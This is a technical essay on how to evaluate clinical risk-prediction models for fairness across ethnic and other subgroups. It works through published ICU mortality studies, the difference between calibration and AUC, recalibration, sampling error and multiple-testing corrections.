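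The best-known evidence on scores that hospitals already use is *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The study used data on 166,751 patients from two US databases: eICU, which covers 208 hospitals in 2014–15, and MIMIC-III, which covers one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012.

Researchers tested APACHE IVa on the eICU data and OASIS on the Boston data. Both scores use data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. APACHE IVa uses 142 variables and OASIS uses ten.

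| | Hispanic | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa: patients | 5,057 | 15,299 | 100,694 | 1,869 |
| Predicted deaths | 12.2% | 11.9% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| Observed deaths | 8.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| SMR | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| OASIS: patients | 1,784 | 4,853 | 35,997 | 1,189 |
| Predicted deaths | 11.8% | 13.5% | 14.1% | 13.9% |
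| Observed deaths | 7.5% | 9.1% | 11.4% | 13.1% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| SMR | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

APACHE IVa overpredicted deaths in every group, but most for Black patients. The two groups with the highest AUCs, Hispanic and Black patients, had the lowest SMRs. If a hospital scaled down every prediction so that the SMR for White patients was 1, the SMR for Black patients would still be 0.88. The difference in SMR between Black and White patients was statistically significant for both scores (p < 0.0001).

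APACHE IVa's AUC was only 0.01 higher for Black patients than for White patients, so it is safer to say that the model ranked Black patients at least as well than to say it ranked them better. With OASIS, the AUCs were almost identical and did not differ significantly. Most of the study's evidence therefore shows similar AUCs hiding different calibration, rather than metrics that clearly rank the two groups in opposite orders.

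Sarkar and colleagues also examined SOFA, which scores the function of six organ systems. SOFA doesn't give a probability, so they compared death rates among patients with similar scores. At scores of 0 to 7, the death rates for Black and White patients were 5.2% and 6.1% in the eICU data, and 5.6% and 7.9% in the Boston data. At scores above 11, the differences between ethnic groups were not significant in either database. SOFA's AUC was highest for Black patients in both databases. The results were somewhat urgent in 2021 because pandemic guidelines for rationing care used SOFA scores.

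The study considers several explanations but tests none of them:

- Drift could explain why all the SMRs are below 1, but it should have affected all groups alike.
- Better care for Black and Hispanic patients would lower their SMRs. Sarkar and colleagues think this unlikely, given other research on their treatment.
- Chronic conditions may distort the readings. Patients with long-standing high creatinine or bilirubin, or with obesity, can look more acutely ill than they are.
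- Black and Hispanic patients were younger, and may have had fewer chronic diseases that add to the danger of an acute illness.
- About 70% of the patients used to develop and validate APACHE IVa and OASIS were White.

The third and fourth explanations make opposite assumptions about whether these groups have more or less chronic disease. Both could be true of different diseases, but APACHE IVa already takes age and chronic conditions into account. The last explanation seems weak on its own, because White patients made up 82% of each test database, a larger share than in the development data. However, the test databases exclude patients of unknown ethnicity.

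I find the distorted baseline the most plausible of these explanations, but the study does not include the data that could settle it, such as patients' creatinine before they fell ill.

Hospitals also use these scores to compare units, and they take an SMR below 1 as a sign of good care. Sarkar and colleagues note that a unit with mostly Black patients would look better than one with mostly White patients simply because the score overpredicts deaths among Black patients.

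### Later studies of other models

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) shows a clearer conflict between AUC and calibration. The study followed 4,230 patients in Southern California after surgery and predicted whether their cancer would return within three years. A model without race as a predictor was almost perfectly calibrated overall, with a calibration slope of 1.00. Its AUC was highest for Black patients (0.79, against 0.76 for White patients), but its calibration error was also highest for Black patients, with a slope of 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93). The model gave low-risk Black patients scores that were too high and high-risk Black patients scores that were too low.

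The high AUC and the high slope may both come from a wide spread in patients' real risks. A slope above 1 means that these risks are further apart than the patients' scores, and a wider spread of risk makes patients easier to rank. Group B, with a slope of 1.44, also has a much higher AUC than we would expect from its scores.

De Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, report a larger gap. Their model predicted whether patients would be diagnosed with depression in the first month of cancer treatment. The AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.74 for White patients, yet the model underestimated Black patients' risk. But fewer than 20 Black patients in the cohort had the diagnosis, and the test set contained a third of the cohort, so both findings for Black patients may rest on about half a dozen cases. In the comparison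 by sex, which included far more patients, the AUC was 0.74 for women and 0.73 for men, but the model underestimated risk for women and overestimated it for men.

AUC and calibration conflict mildly in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The AUC was higher for Black patients (0.712) than for White patients (0.689), though the confidence intervals overlapped. The ICI, which measures average calibration error, was also higher for Black patients, at 0.015 compared with 0.008 to 0.012 in the other subgroups by race and sex. Small samples can't explain the higher ICI, because Black patients were the larger racial group. However, an average error of 1.5 percentage points is small when about 30% of patients have the outcome.

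Observed and predicted events matched in both racial groups, but this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. The model includes Black race as a predictor, and Harris and colleagues checked the subgroups on the same data they used to fit it. When an ordinary logistic regression includes a term for a group, its predicted total for that group always matches the observed total in the data used to fit it.

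In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) found that a melanoma classifier was miscalibrated in ways its AUC did not reveal. They tested the classifier, which had won a 2020 competition, on 10,982 skin images. Its AUC was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men. By age, it was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients. Within each age band, the difference between men and women was not significant.

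Dominique and colleagues tested calibration by training auxiliary models to predict where the scores would be too high or too low, then checking on other data whether those predictions succeeded more often than chance would. They found both overestimation and underestimation, and apart from the score itself, age was the most important feature in locating them. They set the tolerance to zero, so with this many images the test could reject a model for errors too small to matter. The study also provides little evidence about dark skin. In its second dataset, the only one that recorded skin tone, just 22 of the 603 lesions came from the fourth of the six standard skin types.

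### Recalibrating one group

Once a hospital knows that a group's scores are wrong, it can correct them without building a new model. Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting by adjusting the intercept, which multiplies all the odds by one factor, and refitting the whole model if there are enough patients. An intermediate option is to correct both the intercept and the slope. Group B has only two scores, so correcting both is enough to match its observed death rates exactly.

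| Group B | Low score | High score | SMR | Log score | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.582 | 0.838 | 91.2% |
| Intercept corrected | 0.066 | 0.490 | 1.00 | 0.253 | 0.838 | 87.0% |
| Intercept and slope corrected | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.241 | 0.838 | 91.2% |

The recalibration already described is the full correction, and it puts Group B ahead of Group A on all three metrics. Correcting only the intercept gives most of the improvement in log score, but it moves the higher score just below the threshold, so the model flags nobody and accuracy falls to the no-information rate.

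These figures use the same patients to estimate the correction and to test it, which makes the correction look better than it would on new patients. With real data, a hospital should test the correction on other patients, and it needs enough patients to estimate the correction in the first place. The standard error of an SMR is roughly the SMR divided by the square root of the number of deaths. With 130 deaths, that is about 9% of the SMR. With only six events, as for Black patients in the depression study, it would be about 40%, so a correction for them could easily do more harm than good.

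When Khor and colleagues fitted a separate model for each racial group, AUC fell in every group compared with the model without race, and it fell more for minorities than for White patients. A single model with interaction terms between race and every other predictor did no better. Its calibration slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58, a sign of overfitting.

A hospital also has to decide which groups to check, and Neher and Wolfson's method can search for them. It sorts patients by one characteristic at a time, such as age or blood pressure, and compares the cumulative shares of observed and predicted deaths. It then splits the patients at the point where those shares differ most and repeats the search within each part. In data from a heart attack trial, it identified groups, defined by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure, in which models performed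 differently. Because the method compares shares of deaths rather than totals, it won't detect a model that overpredicts by the same factor for everyone.

### Whether to use race

Recalibrating by race gives two patients with the same clinical findings different scores because of their race. The argument for it is that scores become more accurate for patients for whom the original model worked poorly. When Khor and colleagues added race to their model and let its effect vary with cancer stage, the calibration slope for Black patients improved from 1.51 to 1.09. At a 5% threshold, the share of recurrences missed among Hispanic patients fell from 12.0% to 9.2%. The model's errors already differed by race when race was left out, so omitting it had not made the model neutral.

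The change that brought this improvement also raised the share of missed recurrences among White patients from 3.1% to 7.9% and widened the largest gap between groups in false-positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Net benefit at the 5% threshold rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, flagging everyone would still have been better than using the model. About 6% of the Hispanic patients it scored below 5% had a recurrence, so it was still miscalibrated for them at the decision threshold.

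Opponents of using race argue that it is a social category and a poor stand-in for whatever causes the difference in risk. They say that including it in a formula can make the effects of racism look like biology, and means judging individuals by their group's average. The categories are also crude. Sarkar and colleagues point out that "Asian" covers people of Indian, Filipino and Chinese descent, among others, whose results may differ. They warn that "a mere race adjustment might further the disparity in care", and would rather add socioeconomic data and specific biomarkers to the models.

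Khor and colleagues describe the dispute as one between two ideas of fairness. One is that patients with similar clinical characteristics should get the same care regardless of race, which supports leaving race out of the model. The other is that disadvantaged groups should get the resources they need to reach similar outcomes, which supports including race when outcomes differ and no other variable can take its place.

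Other measurements can sometimes replace race in a model. Khor and colleagues cite work on kidney function and urinary tract infections in which researchers did this without losing accuracy in any group. Where possible, this seems clearly better than including race, because it addresses the cause of the error and helps patients of any race affected by that cause. For example, if chronically raised creatinine explains the intensive-care results, a model that compared each patient's creatinine with their own earlier readings would also correct the scores of White patients with kidney disease.

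Where no such measurement exists, the choice depends partly on why the scores are wrong. Recalibration fits the scores to recorded outcomes, so if doctors underdiagnose depression in one group, it will lower that group's scores and hide the underdiagnosis. If a group's death rate is low because the model's warnings led to effective treatment, lowering its scores could take that treatment away. Adding race to the model doesn't always help. When de Hond and colleagues tried it, neither AUC nor calibration improved, and they suggested recalibrating within groups or choosing separate thresholds as a next step.

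## The eICU mortality study, its decomposition and its sampling error

Sarkar and colleagues found that APACHE IVa overpredicts deaths in the eICU database, most of all for Black patients. Flores and colleagues used the same database in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

The study used APACHE IV's predictions of death in hospital from the openly downloadable part of eICU. *eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2021) describes this part as just over 2,500 intensive-care stays from 20 of the larger hospitals, out of more than 200,000 admissions in the full database. It is meant for researchers to examine the data's structure and test their code before deciding whether to use the full version. About 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so the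 results for African American patients rest on roughly 250 stays and 25 deaths.

The classifier's accuracy and AUC were both higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. Its clipped cross entropy, which Flores and colleagues also call the clipped log score, was worse for African American patients.

### Accuracy averaged over a range of base rates

The clipped log score is not the ordinary log score. When misses and false alarms count equally, it is an average of accuracies, so higher is better. The calculation has four steps:

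1. Choose a lower and an upper bound for the base rate. In the eICU analysis, the bounds are the two groups' own death rates. For Groups A and B, they would be 13% and 20%.
2. Pick a base rate in that range. Reweight the group's deaths and survivors to match it, and adjust the odds of every risk score for the new base rate, as under label shift.
3. Flag every patient whose adjusted score is at least 0.5, and calculate the weighted accuracy. This is the prior-adjusted accuracy at that base rate.
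4. Average the result over the whole range, giving equal weight to equal intervals of log odds.

Flores and colleagues average over log odds because a condition can be many times more common in one population than in another. For a prevalence range of 0.01% to 1%, this puts about half of the weight above 0.1%, whereas averaging over plain percentages would put 91% there. For a range of 13% to 20%, the choice makes little difference.

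Groups A and B give these results:

| Base rate | Group A | Group B | Group B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| 15% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 17% | 84.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 19% | 84.3% | 19.0% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 20.0% | 89.8% |
| Average from 13% to 20% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 90.5% |

Group B does better until the base rate reaches 18.3%, when its adjusted lower score passes 0.5 and the model flags everyone, as in the earlier reweighting example. Group B is ahead on accuracy and AUC but behind on the clipped log score. Flores and colleagues found the same conflict in eICU.

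There is a shortcut that avoids working through every base rate. Call the bounds a and b, and let t be a patient's score after adjustment to a base rate of 50%. Clip t, which means raising it to 1 − b if it is lower than that and lowering it to 1 − a if it is higher. Then

average accuracy = [mean over deaths of ln(t / (1 − b)) + mean over survivors of ln((1 − t) / a)] / (log odds of b − log odds of a)

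The logarithms come from averaging over base rates. For a patient who dies, the model correctly raises a flag at every base rate π from 1 − t to b. Equal weight per unit of log odds gives each π a weight of 1/(π(1 − π)). Deaths count in proportion to π, so the weight on a death is 1/(1 − π), and its integral from 1 − t to b is ln(t / (1 − b)). For Group A, the formula gives (0.041 + 0.397) / 0.515 = 0.852, as in the table.

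### What the clipping ignores

Like the restricted scores described earlier, the clipped log score does not count errors outside its range. As Group B's base rate moves from 13% to 20%, only patients with original scores between 37% and 50% can change classification. Patients with lower scores stay unflagged and those with higher scores stay flagged, however wrong their probabilities are.

Group B's lower score of 40% happens to fall inside the window. If the model had given those 850 patients 35% instead, the average accuracy would be 90.5%, and Group B would beat Group A on the clipped log score as well as on accuracy and AUC. Yet 35% would still be far too high, since only 4% of these patients die. The ordinary log score would reflect this, at 0.522 for Group B against 0.395 for Group A.

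### Splitting the accuracy gap by base rate

Flores and colleagues split the accuracy gap into two parts. One is the average gap when both groups have the same base rate, and the other is whatever remains, which they attribute to the difference in base rates. For Group B minus Group A, in percentage points:

accuracy gap (+7.2) = gap at equal base rates (−9.7) + base-rate part (+16.9)

(Two formulas in the paper's appendix, for the base-rate part and for the average accuracy, have reversed signs, which the calculations here correct.)

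The differences have the same signs in the public eICU data. Accuracy was lower for African American patients across the range of shared base rates, and Flores and colleagues conclude that label shift fully accounts for these patients' higher ordinary accuracy.

That conclusion depends on how the calculation treats the scores. When we reweighted Groups A and B without changing who was flagged, the difference in base rates explained only 1.4 to 2.1 points of the 7.2-point gap. Here it appears to explain 16.9 points, because the method adjusts Group B's wrong scores and then uses the results to decide who is flagged. If the decisions stayed fixed, Group B would lead at every base rate, since its true-positive and true-negative rates are both higher. The "base-rate part" therefore includes damage from miscalibration that appears only when someone adjusts the scores. The calculation is right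 for a hospital that would adjust them, but most alerts fire at a set score.

A recent audit of chest X-rays provides real data for the fixed-decision version. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 images to test a model that detects an enlarged heart. Accuracy was 83% for Black patients and 87% for White patients, although the AUCs were almost equal (0.86 and 0.85).

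| | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Accuracy | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 60% | 89% | 83% | 21% |
| White patients | 43% | 94% | 87% | 14% |

The last column follows from the other three. If 21% of the White patients' images had shown an enlarged heart, accuracy for them would also have been about 83%. If the base rate had been 14% in both groups, accuracy would still have been about two points higher for White patients. These figures are rough because the inputs are rounded, but the difference in base rates explains at least half of this gap without any adjustment of the scores.

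### Splitting the average gap into sharpness and calibration

The second decomposition starts from the average gap at equal base rates, which is −9.7 points for Group B. Flores and colleagues recalibrate the scores within each group and repeat the calculation. The gap between the recalibrated models measures the difference in sharpness, and the rest measures the difference in calibration:

average gap (−9.7) = sharpness (+5.3) + calibration (−15.0)

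In the public eICU data, the predictions were sharper for African American patients but badly miscalibrated, and the calibration loss outweighed the gain in sharpness. Miscalibration barely reduced accuracy for Caucasian patients. Flores and colleagues stress that sharpness and calibration loss are in the same units, here points of accuracy. An analyst who has only an AUC and a separate calibration index cannot tell whether a lead of 0.02 on one makes up for a deficit of 0.02 on the other.

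Because the method recalibrates the scores on the same patients it then evaluates, chance makes a group look both sharper and worse calibrated than it is. If the scores are already correct and an analyst replaces them with the observed death rates in five bands, the ordinary log score falls by about 5/(2N), where N is the number of patients. That is about 0.010 for 250 patients and 0.001 for 1,900. Chance therefore tends to make the smaller group look sharper but miscalibrated, although this bias alone is too small to produce a gap like Group B's.

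### The full database and the mortality ratios

Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the public subset is small and write that once they draw the confidence intervals, "we can't really conclude anything". The gap between the groups lies well within the 95% interval, so the decomposition illustrates the method but is not evidence about APACHE IV.

The same analysis on the full database shows the same signs but far smaller effects. Calibration is quite good, most of the loss comes from limited sharpness, and the model serves the two groups about equally well. Any difference in clinical usefulness comes largely from the difference in death rates.

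This seems hard to reconcile with the SMRs that Sarkar and colleagues found in the same database (0.67 for Black patients and 0.76 for White patients). Calibration is worse for Black patients in both analyses, but the problem is serious in one and minor in the other.

The difference between the measures probably explains much of this. An SMR adds up the predictions for all patients, most of whom have low risks, while the clipped log score depends on patients close to the threshold. With the death rates in Sarkar and colleagues' data as the bounds (8.0% for Black patients and 8.7% for White patients), the only patients who could cross the threshold are Black patients with scores between about 48% and 50% and White patients with scores between 50% and 52%. Overestimating an 8% risk as 12% would not change the clipped log score. Sarkar and colleagues also found better calibration among the sickest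 patients, which fits with good calibration near a score of 50%.

Both accounts can therefore be right. APACHE's overprediction matters little for a decision that depends on whether death is more likely than survival. It matters more for comparing hospitals by SMR, or for any decision with a threshold around 10%. The two studies also use different versions of APACHE and may exclude different patients, which may explain some of the disagreement.

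### Whether label shift fits a future death

Both decompositions assume label shift, which suits diagnosis better than predicting a later death. Flores and colleagues call label shift "incoherent" in weather forecasting, because tomorrow's rain does not cause today's air pressure. They exclude cases where the features come before the outcome from the paper's scope. Predicting death from a patient's first day in intensive care looks like such a case, yet the eICU analysis treats the comparison at equal base rates as the causal effect of holding the outcome fixed.

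Group A shows how much the assumption can matter. Its base rate can fall from 20% to 13% through either label shift or covariate shift, which here means fewer high-risk patients.

| Group A at a base rate of 13% | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients per 1,000 | 165 | 60 |
| Their risk of death | 47% | 60% |
| Risk of the other patients | 6% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.625 |
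| Accuracy at 0.5, with correct scores | 87.0% | 88.2% |

The accuracies are close, but the correct decisions differ. Under label shift, flagging nobody at a threshold of 0.5 is correct. Under covariate shift, a hospital that made the same adjustment would fail to flag 60 patients who each have a 60% risk. The AUCs also differ, as expected from van Amsterdam's argument about prognostic models.

The published eICU figures allow a rough test of whether Black and White patients differ only by label shift. If they did, the group with the lower death rate would also have the lower average predicted risk, because survivors tend to score lower. In Sarkar and colleagues' data, Black patients had a lower death rate than White patients (8.0% against 8.7%) but a higher average predicted risk (11.9% against 11.4%). The differences are small, but they run in opposite directions, which label shift alone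 would not produce. Covariate shift could produce this pattern only if APACHE overpredicts more for the kinds of patient who are more common among Black patients.

The reweighting itself remains valid. Flores and colleagues note that anyone can reweight deaths and survivors without changing the mix of patients within either. But it becomes doubtful that the reweighted group resembles any real group of patients with that death rate, and therefore that the base rate *causes* the accuracy gap. The finding on sharpness and calibration is more secure, because the ordinary log score splits into the same two parts at each group's actual base rate, with no assumption about shift.

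### How uncertain an AUC is with 25 deaths

In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUC. Let A be the AUC, D the number of deaths and S the number of survivors. Then

standard error² = [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D × S)

Q₁ is the chance that two random patients who die both outrank one random survivor, and Q₂ is the chance that one random patient who dies outranks two random survivors. Hanley and McNeil approximate these as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A).

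For 250 patients with 25 deaths and an AUC of 0.87, Q₁ is 0.770 and Q₂ is 0.810. The formula gives

(0.113 + 0.312 + 11.787) / 5,625 = 0.00217

The standard error is the square root, 0.047, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.96, which is wide enough to include both a mediocre model and an almost perfect one.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths. Doubling the number of deaths would reduce the standard error from 0.046 to 0.033, while doubling the number of survivors would barely change it. The number of patients in a group who had the outcome is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the size of the group.

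A comparison also has to allow for error in the other group's AUC. If there were 1,900 Caucasian patients with 190 deaths and an AUC of 0.86, the standard error of that AUC would be 0.017, and the gap between the groups would have to reach almost 0.10 to be statistically significant. Even in the full database, with about 1,200 deaths among Black patients, the standard error of the gap is about 0.007. Sarkar and colleagues' AUCs of 0.87 and 0.86 differ by little more than that.

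Calibration is also hard to measure with 25 deaths. An SMR of 0.67 would have a standard error of about 0.13 in the public subset, which is too large to distinguish it from 0.76.

### Bootstrapping a log score

The log score is an average of one penalty per patient, so it is easy to bootstrap. For a group of 250 patients, an analyst draws 250 penalties at random with replacement, averages them, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the 95% confidence interval. Flores and colleagues point out that the clipped log score is also easy to bootstrap, because an analyst can calculate each patient's contribution once and then resample the contributions.

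That shortcut treats the group's death rate as known. The death rate is used to adjust every score, and in the eICU analysis it also sets one of the bounds. With 25 deaths among 250 patients, the true death rate could easily be 7% or 13%. It is safer to repeat the whole calculation, including any recalibration, for each resample. If some patients have several stays, the bootstrap should draw patients instead of stays, because two stays by one person are not independent.

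Other metrics need other methods. Sadatsafavi and colleagues list DeLong's method for the AUC (which does without Hanley and McNeil's approximations for Q₁ and Q₂) and the bootstrap for the ICI. Because each metric has its own sampling error, a sample can be large enough for one and too small for another. Suppose Groups A and B had only 250 patients each, with the same proportions as before:

| Metric | Gap between groups | Standard error of the gap | Gap / standard error |
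|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 7.2 points | 2.9 points | 2.5 |
| AUC | 0.088 | 0.054 | 1.6 |
| Log score | 0.188 | 0.048 | 4.0 |

A ratio above about 2 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The gaps in accuracy and log score would be significant, but the AUC gap would not. An auditor who tested all three might wrongly conclude that the groups do not differ in AUC.

This order does not hold in general, because the log score can be very unstable when a model gives extreme probabilities. If one of 250 patients dies after the model gave a 1% risk, that death alone adds 0.018 to the group's log score. At a predicted risk of 0.1%, it adds 0.028. The patient is missing from about 37% of bootstrap samples and appears two or more times in about 26%, so the score varies more between samples and the interval widens.

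The bootstrap cannot allow for errors that the sample does not contain. If one patient in 500 dies after a confident prediction of survival, a group of 250 has a 61% chance of including no such patient. The group's log score will then look too good and its interval will be too narrow. A larger group will almost certainly include a few such deaths, so the smaller group can score better simply because its sample contains none. Clipping the predictions limits how much any one patient can change the log score, but the score then does not measure extreme errors at all.

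All these intervals show how much a fixed model's performance would vary with a different set of patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues add the uncertainty from having developed the model on a limited sample. In their case study, this accounted for 12% of the total variance for the Brier score but 78% for the calibration slope. The usual interval is the relevant one for auditing a finished product such as APACHE IV. The wider interval matters when asking whether a new model built the same way would serve a group well. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also note that a model's predictions are less certain in a population where many people have a characteristic whose effect the developers could estimate only roughly.

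### Subgroups too small for a test to resolve

A non-significant difference may mean that two groups are alike, or only that there were too few patients to tell. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied this using artificial data with disparities they had built in. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups along 15 characteristics, such as race, age, income and insurance. They measured disparity as the larger of the gaps between groups in true-positive rate and in false-positive rate (one minus the true-negative rate).

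For each characteristic they calculated a minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that a test would find 80% of the time:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

Here n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group, and 0.3 is an assumed rate. The factor 2.80 combines the 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection.

| Characteristic | Average gap | Patients with the outcome in the smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
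|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but reached significance less often, because the smallest racial group contained few patients with the outcome. For age, the test found no significant gap in any disease, but its minimum detectable effect was 0.33, so it could not have reliably detected a gap of 0.113. Roy and colleagues conclude that this result is not evidence of equal treatment by age. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was smaller than the minimum detectable effect.

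That last figure understates how sensitive the tests were. The gap by neighbourhood deprivation was also below its minimum detectable effect, yet it was significant in all 16 diseases, probably because the formula describes the smallest group, while the test can also detect differences between larger groups. The formula is more useful for judging how far to trust a result of "no difference" than for dismissing a difference that a test has found.

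In the public eICU subset, which has 25 deaths, the minimum detectable effect is 0.36. If the model flagged 70% of the Caucasian patients who died and 40% of the African American patients who died, an audit of this size could easily miss that 30-point gap. Detecting a gap of five percentage points would take about 1,300 deaths in each group, or 13,000 patients per group at a death rate of 10%.

Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. Roy and colleagues found their largest average gap, 0.703, when they divided patients by both race and insurance. However, the smallest group had only about three patients with the outcome, and with three such patients the true-positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The minimum detectable effect was 1.02, above the largest possible gap of 1. They had not planned a test for these combinations and do not present the gap as a finding.

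### Testing many groups and metrics at once

The opposite error becomes likely when an audit makes many comparisons. If there are no real differences and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Four ethnic groups form six pairs, so comparing each pair on accuracy, AUC and log score takes 18 tests. These tests share patients, so they are not independent and the exact chance differs, but a false alarm is still more likely than in a single test. Roy and colleagues ran 240 tests, which would produce 12 false alarms on average if no disparities existed.

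They dealt with this by using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/m, the second with 2 × 5%/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The last p-value that is at or below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. With five tests:

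| p-value | Limit | Counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, the fourth result would also have been significant. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 5%/m, only the first result would be significant.

Any correction makes real disparities harder to find, which is a serious problem when the groups are already small. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing a few groups and one main metric before looking at the data, but only for groups that someone thought of in advance. Bissoto and colleagues instead let an algorithm sort the chest X-rays into 15 groups, and found accuracies from 61% to 92%, a wider range than among groups defined by recorded characteristics such as race, sex and type of image.

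The results again depended on the metric. Accuracy differed significantly from that of the remaining patients in 11 of the 15 groups, the true-positive rate in 7, and the AUC in only one. The group whose AUC differed shows another risk of searching for subgroups. The algorithm formed the groups using the model's own predictions, and this group consisted mainly of patients the model had flagged. Its true-positive rate was 98% and its true-negative rate 2%, roughly what any group of flagged patients would show. A search like this can suggest where to look, but an auditor should confirm the gap in new patients, using a definition of the group that does not depend on the model's output.

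## Whether unequal metrics show that a model is unfair

Audits of clinical models often treat a gap in some metric as evidence of unfairness. The argument, spelled out, is:

1. A fair model serves every group equally well.
2. The metric measures how well the model serves a group.
3. The metric differs between two groups.
4. So the model is unfair to the group with the worse value.

The argument implies that our example model is unfair to Group A if the metric is accuracy or AUC, and to Group B if it is the log score. A model could wrong two groups in different ways, but this one doesn't. Group A's scores are exactly right, and if the records contain nothing else that bears on these patients' risk, no model could do better for them.

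A difference in the metric may be only sampling error, as it may be in the public eICU data, but from here on we assume the difference is real.

### The best possible model can have unequal metrics

A metric is much weaker evidence of how well a model serves a group than it seems. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine a perfect model, which they define as one that gives each patient the true frequency of the outcome among patients with the same features. That is the most the data allow, though it doesn't identify exactly who will die. They find that even this model is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of the settings they consider.

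The model predicts correct risks for groups A, C and D, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 84%, 95% and 80% respectively, and its log scores are 0.395, 0.164 and 0.493.

Pfohl and colleagues then trace the gap to how the groups differ. Like van Amsterdam, they treat prognosis and diagnosis separately. In prognosis, the groups may differ in their features (covariate shift) or in their risk at the same features (outcome shift), for instance because one group gets treatment later. In diagnosis, they may differ in how common the disease is (label shift) or in the symptoms it produces (presentation shift). In either setting, a "complex" shift combines both differences.

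A variable accounts for the gap if patients with the same value of it have the same mix of scores and outcomes in every group. The gap then exists only because the groups contain different proportions of each kind of patient. For the best possible model, the candidates are the features, the outcome and the model's own scores:

| Setting | Accounts for the gap if the model ignores group membership | Accounts for the gap if the model uses it |
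|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features, or scores | Features, or scores |
| Label shift | Outcome | Scores |
| Outcome shift | None of them | Scores |
| Presentation shift | None of them | Scores |
| Complex shift | None of them | Scores |

Every entry in the last column is "scores" because the best model that uses group membership is calibrated in every group, so any remaining gap between groups comes from case mix.

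### Comparing like with like

This suggests a controlled evaluation, which Pfohl and colleagues carry out as follows:

1. Choose a control variable, such as the features.
2. Pool the patients from all groups, and weight each one by the probability that someone with their value of the variable belongs to the group under study.
3. Calculate the metric on the weighted pool.
4. Subtract the result from the group's own metric. If the difference is zero, the control variable accounts for the gap.

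Group E is the version of Group A from the earlier covariate-shift example with a base rate of 13%. It has 60 high-risk patients per 1,000 and an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 200 per 1,000 and 84.0% in Group A.

To evaluate Group E, we pool all 2,000 patients and weight them to match Group E's mix of low-risk and high-risk patients. Group E has 940 of the 1,740 low-risk patients, so every low-risk patient in the pool gets a weight of 0.54. It has 60 of the 260 high-risk patients, so every high-risk patient gets a weight of 0.23. The weighted pool's accuracy is 88.2%. The same steps give 84.0% for Group A. Each group's own accuracy equals that of its weighted pool, so the 4.2-point gap between the groups comes entirely from Group A having more high-risk patients.

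An older way of reweighting divides by these probabilities instead, so a few patients with tiny probabilities can dominate the result. Using the probabilities themselves as weights avoids this problem because they can't exceed 1.

### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. For each setting they generated 70,000 people in two groups, fitted models to 50,000 of them and evaluated the models on the rest. We can work out the best achievable results for two of the settings from the formulas that generated the data, assuming that the model knows each person's group:

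| Setting | Base rate | Accuracy at 0.5 | True-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift, first group | 10% | 93% | 46% | 0.92 |
| Label shift, second group | 50% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Presentation shift, first group | 50% | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |
| Presentation shift, second group | 50% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |

Under label shift, the groups' true-positive rates differ by 38 percentage points, although nobody could improve the model. Under presentation shift, their AUCs differ by 0.16 even though their base rates are equal.

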